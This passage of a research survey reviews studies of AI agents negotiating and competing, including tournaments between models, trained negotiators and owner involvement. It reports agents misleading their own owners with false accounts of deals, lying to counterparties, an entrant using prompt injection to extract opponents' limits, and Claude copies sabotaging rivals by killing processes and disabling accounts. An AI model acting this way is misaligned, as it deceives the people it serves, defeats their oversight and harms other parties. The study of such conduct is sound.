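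This limits what greater strength can do. If a defender finds four of the ten flaws, an attacker that finds only two still has 1.2 usable flaws on average, and one may be enough to break in. A defender that has found all ten is safe even from a far more capable attacker. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits. New code and delays in repairing known flaws favour the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites the model in a study of organisations that lag behind in security and face attackers who have help from AI when the defenders don't. Such defenders may never reach the point where further investment favours them.

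In some fields, defenders may be unable to protect themselves even with a clearly stronger model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an excellent protein-prediction model that can't easily find cures for toxic substances that a somewhat weaker model designed. It is also hard to forecast whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly because both can use the same tools to find flaws.

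### Many weak agents against one strong agent

An owner might prefer many cheap agents to one advanced agent. Suppose a thousand simple agents each have a 1% chance of stealing $1 from a rival, while a single advanced agent has a 50% chance of stealing $20. Both approaches yield $10 on average. The simple agents steal roughly that amount each time and slowly drain the rival. The advanced agent gets $20 or nothing, and stealing $20 early may leave the rival unable to pay for its own agents.

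This comparison leaves out running costs. At 2 cents per attempt, the thousand agents would cost $20 and lose money. It also treats their attempts as independent, but copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, so one repair could stop them all. It assumes that both sides can see everything that happens, which rules out traps that a more able agent might set. Most importantly, it assumes that each simple agent has some chance of success, since adding copies doesn't help if the target is beyond their ability.

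### Repeated encounters

A small disadvantage can become a large one if the same agents meet repeatedly. Suppose two agents start with $100 each and contest $1 at a time, and the stronger one wins 51% of the rounds. If they continue until one has all the money, the stronger agent wins 98% of the time. If they started with $10 each, it would win 60% of the time. These figures come from the contest function, with strengths of 51 and 49 and m equal to the number of dollars each agent starts with.

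The longer contest takes about 4,800 rounds on average. Two people might need years to finish it, but agents that settle a round every few seconds could finish within a day. But neither agent in the example can leave or earn money elsewhere. A 51–49 disadvantage would not ruin a household that has a salary and can change sellers.

The loser's odds can also get worse from one round to the next if it gives up something it needs later. In 1939, Finland refused to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns feared he would use the advantage to press for more, and that this distrust may have contributed to a war neither side wanted. An agent that lets a counterparty read its owner's inbox to close one deal takes a similar risk, because the emails may show how much the owner would pay in the next deal.

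## Simulated negotiations between models of unequal capability

Researchers can't work out from theory how much skill helps when AI agents bargain, so they measure it in simulations. They give the agents the same instructions, change only the model behind each one and let them negotiate thousands of times. In the usual tournament, every model plays both buyer and seller against every other model over the same goods, so an easy role or a cheap item can't explain the result. No real money is at stake, and the owners exist only in the prompts.

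### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, ran the simulations behind Pei's remark that stronger agents exploit weaker ones. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and had a language model estimate the wholesale costs. They used 50 of these products in the tournament. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. The researchers set the budget at five levels, from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale. The nine models, all since superseded, ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

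The discount GPT-3.5 got as a buyer varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, while the discount it gave as a seller varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying. The pattern is similar for DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, which got discounts of between 6% and 17% from four sellers and gave the same four models between 3% and 6%. GPT-3.5's discounts as a seller could have varied so little because it gave every buyer a large one, which left a skilful buyer little to add, but that wouldn't explain the result for DeepSeek-R1, which gave small discounts.

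The retail price probably explains much of this. A weak buying agent usually paid no more than that price, which is what a shopper who never haggles would have paid, while a weak selling agent could give away its owner's whole margin.

To measure how much weaker agents lose, Zhu and colleagues started from negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides. Replacing the buyer with one of three weaker models raised the average price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller lowered it by 7% to 14%. The researchers describe the 14% as lost profit, but they calculated it from the average price paid, so it is directly comparable with the buyer's 2%. The loss of profit would be larger. If a seller's costs were 70% of the original price, a 14% price cut would eliminate almost half of its profit.

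These averages have two weaknesses. The average sale was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the averages. GPT-3.5's average discount as a buyer was about 3 percentage points smaller than DeepSeek-R1's, which suggests a somewhat larger loss on an ordinary item. The comparison also covers only 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, so it leaves out the cost of losing a sale.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of any seller but closed too few deals to earn the most overall. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate against number of deals and earned about 13 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Even o3, which got the best prices as both buyer and seller, closed fewer deals than average.

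### Opening high and then conceding

In a tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, the seller model that asked for the most also closed the most deals, even though asking for more might be expected to lose some sales. Five models played every buyer-seller pairing over the same 600 listings, drawn from Craigslist and Amazon data, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings, the buyer's reservation price was above the seller's, so a worthwhile deal was possible. In the other 200, the right result was no deal. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. Agents made binding offers through a separate tool, which distinguished them from prices mentioned in conversation.

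The score multiplies an agent's share of the surplus in completed deals by the proportion of worthwhile deals it completed. An agent that took 60% of the surplus but completed only half of the worthwhile deals would score 30%, the same as one that took 30% and completed them all.

| Model | Score as buyer | Score as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 43% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 46% |
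| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21% | 55% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other seller. At those averages, a seller with a cost of $100 would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. A seller with the same cost that opened at $200 and gave up half its margin each round would go to $150, then $125. A seller that opens high can therefore make bigger concessions and still ask for more.

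A high opening price also lets the seller charge different buyers different prices. A buyer that gives in early pays a high price, while a stubborn one gets further reductions, which saves the sale. o3 took 88% of the surplus against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 68% against another copy of itself. Conceding slowly was less successful. Gemini-2.5-Pro did this as a seller and took a large share, but it closed the fewest deals of the five models.

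Gemini-2.5-Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It raised its bids fastest and finished its negotiations soonest. It came last in its share of the surplus (24%) and in deals closed (86%). The small share is easy to explain, because a buyer that keeps raising its bid shows that it can pay more. The lost deals are harder to explain, since quick concessions should bring prices together. Bergemann and colleagues associate them with a cautious style that led to more walk-aways. But the tournament included only five models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't establish which habit caused which result.

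If the most lopsided results applied to the camera example, where the surplus is $100, a buyer using Gemini-2.5-Flash against o3 would keep about $12 of the surplus and pay $488. A buyer using o3 against DeepSeek-V3 would keep about $62 and pay $438. The $50 difference is far more than the 2% that weak buyers overpaid in the consumer study.

More expensive models did not always get better deals. GPT-4.1 cost about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3 for the same amount of text but got a slightly smaller share as a buyer. All five models received expert advice in their prompts, including to open ambitiously and pace their concessions, so the scores partly measure how well each model used that advice. This may be why o3 closed so many deals here but relatively few in the consumer study, where the researchers chose not to tune the prompts.

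### Deals that lose money

Weak agents sometimes accept terms that are worse than no deal. In the consumer study, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, went over the buyer's budget in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%. GPT-3.5 did each in about 6%. General ability doesn't fully explain how often models broke these limits, since GPT-4o-mini went over budget least often, in 0.4% of cases, while the more capable o3 did so in 2.7%.

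Some buyers' agents with generous budgets revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their instructions discouraged it. The seller then raised its price to match, and the buyer's agent paid more than the retail price. The strongest models avoided this. Across all models, the average discount varied by nearly 9 points with the buyer's budget, and the buyers with the most to spend got the smallest discounts. Part of this difference is automatic, because an agent with a low budget can't stay within it without a large discount.

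Liang and Xu studied a harder negotiation, in which a buyer and a supplier had to agree on both a quantity and a total payment. Each unit cost the supplier $30 and would retail for $60, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. They tested nine models: a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older or smaller baseline from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Every agent had instructions to refuse a contract that would lose money. The study covers 9,840 negotiations, including a main set of 2,160 in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

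Baseline models made contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of these negotiations, mid-tier models in 0.6% and flagships in none. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini (36% of its negotiations) and Qwen2.5-14B (20%), which don't reason at length before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the baseline model that does, made them in 3%. In about four-fifths of all the losing contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Both sides ran on the same model, so a stronger opponent didn't cause the losses.

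A stronger opponent can cause an agent to accept more loss-making deals. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 listings where no worthwhile deal was possible. When o3 was the buyer in these, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 9.5% of the time. No other buyer got sellers to accept a loss in more than 0.4% of cases on average. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because o3 gained from another agent's failure to keep to its own limit. But when the seller was also o3, it never agreed to a loss.

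These mistakes may matter less as models improve. By the time of the supply study, mid-tier models had almost stopped making them. But an agent that never accepts a loss can still get a very small share of the gain.

### How much there is to share

Better models also created more combined value for the two sides. In the supply study, pairs of flagships achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain, mid-tier pairs 96.4% and baseline pairs 91.0%. Most of the shortfall came from poorly chosen terms, such as an order of the wrong size, and about a quarter came from failed deals.

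The flagships took longer, though, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the baseline models. When Liang and Xu discounted each deal for delay at the rates in the prompts, the flagships and baseline models were level at about 65%. Those rates were steep, cutting a party's profit by 10% to 60% for each extra round. The penalty is probably far too high for agents that exchange offers in seconds, unless a person has to approve every offer.

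*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) measured joint gains in exercises adapted from business-school negotiation courses. In one, a firm and a consultant settle six terms, including salary, start date and city. They care about different things, so the firm can, for example, offer the consultant's preferred city in return for a lower salary. Pairs of business students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, also a frontier model at the time, achieved only 80%, and two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash achieved 75%.

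The researchers then added two private steps before each message. The model first noted what had happened and what the other side seemed to want, then planned its next move. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90% and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 86%, while GPT-5 barely changed. So an owner may be able to close part of a capability gap by improving the software around the model. In competitive matches where both sides had the extra steps, several weaker models moved up the rankings for negotiations over multiple terms.

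### Against business students

GPT-5 also negotiated against the students, who had just finished a negotiation course at an elite American university. In 68 sessions of an exercise about the price of a building, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus. However, it was always the buyer, so part of its advantage could come from that role.

The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with seven terms, and this time the researchers assigned roles at random. The students got 54% and GPT-5, with its extra planning steps, got 46%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 40. The students had just had coaching in this kind of negotiation. An ordinary shopper without a semester of training might well do worse than they did against a company's agent.

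### Patience as a setting

The supply study also tested bargaining theory's prediction that the more patient side gets more. Both agents knew from their prompts how much value each side's profit lost per round. When the buyer's profit kept 90% of its value each round and the seller's kept 40%, the buyer took 71% of the gain. With the figures reversed, the buyer took 40%. Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium predicts about 91% and 13%, so the models shifted in the predicted direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

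Patience, the tier of the model, which side went first and whether demand was high together explained only about 15% of the total variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The other 85% of the total came from sources outside the design, including the maker of the model and chance. Patience still had a large effect. When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other, changing the two sides' patience moved the buyer's share by about 40 points, while swapping which model sold moved it by about 17.

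Because the prompt states the owner's patience, an owner can give a false figure. Liang and Xu tested whether this helps and found that the best figure to give depends on the model and its role. For owners who actually lost 10% per round, the true figure worked best on average for all nine models as sellers, but five of the nine did better as buyers when the prompt understated the owner's patience. For owners who lost 30% per round, seven of the nine did better as sellers when the prompt overstated it.

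The gains from this are likely to be smaller in practice. The researchers ran 15 negotiations for each combination and picked the best settings after seeing the results, so some of those settings will have done well by luck. The other agent also treated the stated figure as true. A real counterparty would have no reason to believe it, and its owner could change its settings in response.

### Same maker, different makers

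When two models come from the same maker, the more capable one usually gets the better deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers, both against other versions and against DeepSeek-R1. In the 15,000-negotiation tournament, Gemini-2.5-Pro beat Gemini-2.5-Flash in both roles.

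The supply study shows the size of the effect for two OpenAI models. The figures are the buyer's share of the gain.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 38% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35% | 42% |

Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained an owner 3 or 10 points as a buyer and 7 or 14 points as a seller, depending on the opponent. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out longer and earned $931 per deal from GPT-5-mini, compared with $680 when the roles were reversed.

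The results differ when the models come from different makers. Liang and Xu also had three flagship models from different makers negotiate with each other, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. The buyer's shares from these negotiations, and from those of each model against itself, are as follows.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
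| Gemini-3-Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max gets the largest share of any buyer against each of the three sellers but is by far the weakest seller, so no single ranking of ability could explain both results. It may sell poorly because, in its reasoning as a seller, it tended to add a modest margin to its costs, whereas Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming most of the gain.

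Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker predicts who gets the larger share more reliably than its capability rank does. When models faced copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The order stayed the same when agents could exchange only numbers, so it doesn't come from persuasive language alone. But Alibaba's three models ranged from 53% to 91%, a wider spread than the one between the makers' averages. With only nine models from three companies, it's hard to tell whether a company's average reflects a tendency its models share or the results of one unusual model.

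*PieArena* complicates the rule about models from the same maker as well. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had 13 models negotiate with each other over a repair bill, a job offer and a licence for an invention. They estimated a skill score for each model, written θ, after adjusting for role and for who spoke first. If two models have scores θ1 and θ2, the first one's expected share of the gain is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ1 − θ2))

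In the repair bill negotiation, where price was the only term, GPT-5 scored 0.46 and the reference model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 0. This gives GPT-5 an expected share of about 61% against Gemini-2.5-Flash, compared with 50% if the two were equal. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 0.10, which gives an expected share of 52%. Gemini-3-Pro was level with Gemini-2.5-Flash, although it was newer and more capable in general.

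In the two exercises with several terms, GPT-5.2 always calculated its own payoff correctly and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 12% of the time, but their skill scores were too close to tell apart. Gemini-2.5-Flash's score may overstate its skill, because the scores measure how the two sides split a deal, and about 16% of its negotiations overall ended without one.

Part of the explanation may be that some models lie more readily than others. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against human annotators, put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro and about 11% for Grok-4. In the exercises with several terms, agents that lied more than their counterparties got slightly larger shares, by about 2 points for a typical difference in lie rates. In the judge's ratings, some models that lied more had worse reputations, but GPT-5.2 had one of the highest lie rates and one of the best reputations.

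An agent also does not necessarily profit from understanding its counterparty. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) compared 13 models and found that Grok 4.20 estimated its counterparty's type most accurately but captured only a middling amount of the surplus. In theory, such information should be worth a lot, but these agents apparently had trouble using it to make better offers.

A model with broad general ability can lose to a program that follows a simple rule. In the same comparison, a program that conceded on a fixed schedule did better than GPT-4o-mini. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) tested nine language models in a simulated freight market against programs built for bargaining. The models did significantly worse than the two best programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. A version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the larger models, secured a match only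 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit. All nine were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, running on one workstation, so frontier models might do better.

The tournaments suggest that weaker agents get worse terms on average when the gap in capability is wide. In *TERMS-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 3.7 times as much surplus as GPT-4o-mini, which came out about a year and a half earlier. When the gap is narrower, upgrading to a newer model from the same maker will usually help, but general rankings are poor predictors of which model will do better when the two come from different makers. A company choosing between Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2 would want to use Qwen3-Max for buying supplies and GPT-5.2 for selling products.

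## Experiments on information, instructions and special training

In most of the tournaments, researchers used models as their makers had released them. But owners can also train a small model to bargain, use a program built for the purpose, write better instructions, find out more about the other side or take part themselves. Researchers have tested all of these, and some matter more than the choice of model.

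### Training a small model to bargain

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 as a buyer, and it got better prices than much larger models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and software stopped it from selling below cost. The buyer practised on 802 products from Amazon price data.

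For a completed deal, the score was the share of the surplus that the buyer kept:

score = (budget − price) / (budget − cost)

If a camera cost the seller $400 and the buyer's budget was $500, a price of $430 would score 0.7 and a price of $500 would score 0. Ending without a deal also scored 0, and an offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1. In some cases the budget was below the seller's cost, so the best choice was to walk away.

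Before training, the model opened with offers close to its full budget. Within about 12 rounds of training it learned to open very low, but it could not defend these offers well, and many negotiations between rounds 12 and 20 ended in deadlock. It then raised its opening offers slightly and closed more deals. After round 30 it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of the possible deals by arguing for longer.

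In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product with a list price of $70. The untrained model offered $50 and, when the seller countered with $60, went straight to $56. The trained model opened at $10, rose to $25 and then $30, told the seller it could go no higher, and got the product for $30. Its claim was a bluff, and the scoring did not penalize bluffing.

The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 new products, against the kind of seller it had trained with and against GPT-5.4, which had not been part of its training.

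| Buyer | Score against the 30B seller | Deals closed | Score against GPT-5.4 | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.77 | 92% | 0.41 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 92% | 0.18 | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 0.32 | 92% | 0.12 | 93% |
| Untrained 30B model | 0.01 | 73% | −0.27 | 61% |

The trained model's score fell by almost half against the unfamiliar seller, so part of its success probably came from practice against one kind of opponent. It also failed to close a quarter of the possible deals. Liu and colleagues report 0.41 as both its average score and its share of the surplus in completed deals. Both figures can't be right if failed deals score zero. If 0.41 is the share, the average score would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

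The seller's manner also mattered a lot. When the researchers told the seller to beg for a higher price, the trained buyer took 70% of the surplus and GPT-5.4 took 42%. With an insulting seller, the shares were 50% and 14%. When the researchers told the seller to refuse nearly every offer, they were 13% and 2%. So a stubborn seller could take back most of what the buyer had gained from training, but might also lose sales.

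### Gains that did not carry over

A second training study had more mixed results. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against two GPT models, in deals with seven to ten terms. Each seller scored 1 for its ideal contract, 0 for its worst possible one and −0.3 for no deal. The researchers then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations, half against the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and half against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

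The results depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The researchers first used the same rate for models of every size, then tried a rate three times as high with about half as many training steps.

| Size of seller | Score before training | Gain at the original rate | Gain at the tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
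| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

At the original rate, small models seem barely able to learn to negotiate. At the tripled rate, the 4.5-billion model gained more than any other and did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra as sellers. But the trained 2.3-billion model scored 0.46, still below the untrained 12-billion model. The gap between the smallest and largest sellers grew from 0.12 before training to 0.16 at the tripled rate.

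The trained 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.60, well above Claude Sonnet 5 (0.52) and GPT-5.6 Terra (0.50). Training was not the only reason, since the same model had already scored as high as both of them before it was trained. General ability again predicted selling performance poorly.

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained a 2.3-billion seller at ten times the original rate. Its average score rose by 0.05, but most of the gain came against GPT-5.6 Terra, another GPT model like the buyers it had trained against. It scored 0.175 higher against that buyer than against Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the difference for the other 2.3-billion sellers was between 0.03 and 0.08. Its messages also deteriorated, and in 92% of its turns, fragments of the computer-readable offer appeared in the text for the buyer. An owner who tested this seller only against GPT models would have overestimated it. However,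 there was only one test buyer from each company, so the difference may come from those two models rather than from their makers.

The gains were also less certain on used-car sales, which the sellers had never practised. Only two of the eight gains there were clearly above zero, but the researchers ran only 128 negotiations per seller, so they could easily have missed modest gains. They also trained each seller only once, so another run might give somewhat different results.

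How much of the sellers' gain from training came at the buyer's expense also varied. For the two larger sellers at the original rate, about nine-tenths of the gain came out of the buyer's share. At the tripled rate, about half of it did, and the total value of the deals rose.

### Fixed rules and purpose-built programs

An owner may not need a language model. In de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' simulated freight market, language models did badly against the two best bargaining programs. Shippers and carriers negotiated a price for each load, with every shipper bargaining with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired them, favouring cheaper carriers and higher-paying shippers, so an agent could agree a price and still lose the job to a rival.

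One of the two best programs fits a straight line to the other side's offers so far, predicts the next one and calculates which counteroffer has the highest expected value. The other learned to imitate the first program's offers. Both need far less computing power than a language model.

The researchers also compared the language models with a much simpler program that doesn't learn or predict anything. It opens at a set distance from its target, makes each concession half the size of the last and becomes less demanding as time runs out. As a shipper, this program earned significantly more than eight of the nine language models. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged $1,264 per load against the program's $1,163, a difference that could be due to chance.

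The fixed rule beat language models mainly on one side of the market, because the same program did poorly as a carrier. It often agreed to prices below the going rate and lost an average of $61 per load. Four language models did significantly better, but two of them did so mainly because they found a match only 38% and 3% of the time, and a day without a match counted as zero rather than a loss.

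Simple rules have beaten more sophisticated programs elsewhere. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite a strategy called MiCRO, which neither models its opponent nor learns. It outperformed the strongest entries from four years of an annual competition for negotiating programs, because the problems had regularities that a simple approach could use.

The freight market also shows how special training can fail when the market changes. One program was trained by reinforcement learning in one-to-one negotiations, without rivals. As a carrier, it beat all eight other programs when carriers were scarce. But when shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for work, it won a match only 16% of the time, down from 62% in a balanced market. It had never learned that a rival could take a job after the price was agreed. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also practised without rivals, so it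 might struggle similarly when competing for the last item in stock.

These results may understate what language models can do, because the researchers gave each model only one set of instructions. All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops freight negotiation software, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

### Warmth, dominance and tricks

Most owners won't train a model or write bargaining software, but anyone can change an agent's instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries did this. This is the competition in which opposing agents walked away from an entrant focused only on winning. The agents held 180,098 negotiations in all. In the final round, they bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

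GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. An agent with warm instructions was meant to be friendly and understand the other side's needs, while one with dominant instructions was meant to be firm and push for its own interests. Instructions could be both warm and dominant.

Warm agents closed more deals than colder agents. They earned fewer points from each deal that covered several terms, but more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. For example, an agent that gains $55 per deal and closes 80% of its negotiations averages $44 per negotiation, while one that gains $50 per deal and closes 95% averages $47.50.

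Dominant agents claimed more value in the price negotiation and earned more from the deals they closed, but they reached deadlock more often. Their conversations were longer, and they expressed less gratitude. Warm agents asked more questions, which may have helped them find terms both sides could accept.

These findings are correlations because the researchers did not assign warmth at random, and people who thought to ask for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. In Project Deal, Anthropic's trial with real goods, aggressive instructions had no clear effect on results. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and can't leave the negotiation.

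Some of the most successful instructions used tactics that would make little sense between people. An agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection to make counterparties reveal what they were prepared to offer. When a counterparty then proposed something worse, the agent asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. It was one of the best agents at claiming value, but counterparties' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 12%. A bad rating doesn't hurt the owner in a single negotiation. It could matter if the same companies negotiate every month, but the competition did not test repeated dealings.

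The agent that earned the most points in negotiations over several terms was instructed to prepare thoroughly. Before making an offer, it had to work out how much each term was worth, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted, and keep these notes hidden. It ranked in the top 1% for the total value of its deals, and its counterparties gave it the second-highest rating of any agent. An owner could easily copy this approach, but it may help less with newer models that already reason before they answer. GPT-5, for instance, barely improved in *PieArena* when researchers added similar planning steps.

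### Knowing what the other side wants

In theory, an agent that knows its counterparty's limit has a large advantage. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* tested this with a supplier and a purchaser who had up to ten rounds to agree on a price. In one setting, the product cost the supplier $40 and the purchaser would pay up to $120. In the other, the figures were $70 and $150. In both settings, the supplier got its largest share of the $80 surplus when it knew the purchaser's limit. It got 56% in the first, at a price of about $85, and 68% in the second, at about $124. With this information, the supplier opened higher and conceded less.

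Partial information had less predictable effects. A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry lowered the supplier's share slightly in the first setting and raised it in the second. When the supplier knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the two sides almost never reached an agreement in the second setting. The supplier may have demanded too much because it knew its position was strong but not how much the purchaser would concede. The researchers ran each condition only three times, so this last result rests on very few negotiations.

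Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that giving an agent information about its opponent could even help the opponent. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, interior and warranty. In some negotiations, one agent received a ranked list of what mattered to the other. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract.

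| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough that it could be chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. There is no sign that the seller profited from having the list.

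The agents had understood the information, since their private reasoning usually identified the other side's main priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave up its preference instead. This may be partly because developers train models to be agreeable, as Reid and colleagues point out, and an agreeable seller can use a list of the buyer's wishes to decide what to concede.

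Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct the problem with a template that made each agent name a concession and a demand before every offer. The template did not make the deals more efficient, and when both agents had information, the proportion of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

The two experiments gave their agents different kinds of information. A seller who knows that the buyer's price limit is $120 can ask for a little less. A list of the buyer's priorities helps only if the seller plans around it, for example by offering the buyer's favourite interior in exchange for a higher price and holding to that trade over several rounds. The list also left out the buyer's walk-away point, so the seller could not tell how much to ask for.

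The opening price probably matters too. In the car negotiations, the final price followed the first price that either side named and had little to do with how much each side cared about price. Knowing a buyer's limit gives a seller a reason to open higher, but knowing that the buyer wants a luxury interior does not. The importance of the opening offer would also help explain why training worked. The larger sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained received no information about the buyer's preferences, but they learned to set out detailed, favourable terms in their first message. The 12-billion-parameter model did so in 77% of negotiations, up from 2% before training. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and did not test whether it caused the gains.

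So a more capable agent that reads its counterparty well may still gain little from doing so. None of these experiments gave a seller the buyer's exact walk-away point in a deal with many terms. Such a test would show whether not knowing the buyer's limit matters more than the difficulty of trading one term for another.

### When the owner takes part

An owner can also stay involved while the agent bargains. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. The same model played both sides in each run. In some runs, one agent could consult an owner, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who had to approve the final deal. In the others, both agents had only written descriptions of what their owners wanted.

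Having an owner present raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. The gain was 36% in a simple price negotiation but was not significant in two games where the players divided several kinds of item. Agents with an owner present averaged 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and conceded less each time. They also presented their owner's flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17% of runs, compared with 3% otherwise, although this did little to improve the result.

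The owner's advice seems to have produced the gain. The gain disappeared when the owner answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and was 7.0% when the owner gave advice only at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker of the two Anthropic models, gained 19.0%, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained a statistically insignificant 1.7%. Good advice may make up for some of a model's weakness, but the adviser was a capable AI model, and many people would give worse advice.

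Having an owner present also made the agents less honest. In 14.3% of runs, the agent misled or wrongly pressured its own owner, for example by falsely claiming that a seller had refused to lower the price. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in half of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in fewer than 2%. Misconduct towards the other side, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing rival buyers, rose from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of this increase. An AI judge identified the cases from the transcripts.

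Pan and colleagues found no link between this misconduct and higher payouts. When owners were passive, agents still misled or pressured them in 8.6% of runs. In one such run, an agent told its owner it would make a counteroffer, but instead accepted the other side's proposal and blamed "the system". An owner who approves deals without giving advice may therefore get no better price, and may be relying on a false report.

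## Simulated conflicts over shared systems, resources and markets

A bargaining agent can refuse a bad offer or make a counteroffer. Agents that share a server, a budget or a set of customers can do far more to each other, such as shutting down another agent's programs or spending the money first. Most simulations of these conflicts run every agent on the same model, so they can show why agents fight or waste a shared resource, but not whether weaker agents lose to stronger ones.

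### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a "turf war" between three copies of one Claude model. Each copy worked on its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and had to convert a program on a fourth machine to another programming language. Their target languages differed, such as Rust, Go and TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs per model. They had seen similar behaviour in real use.

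With every model, the agents quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work, protected their own, and used more aggressive methods as the run went on. Some wrote programs that repeatedly found and shut down a rival's processes. Others disabled rivals' accounts or disguised their own code as a rival's.

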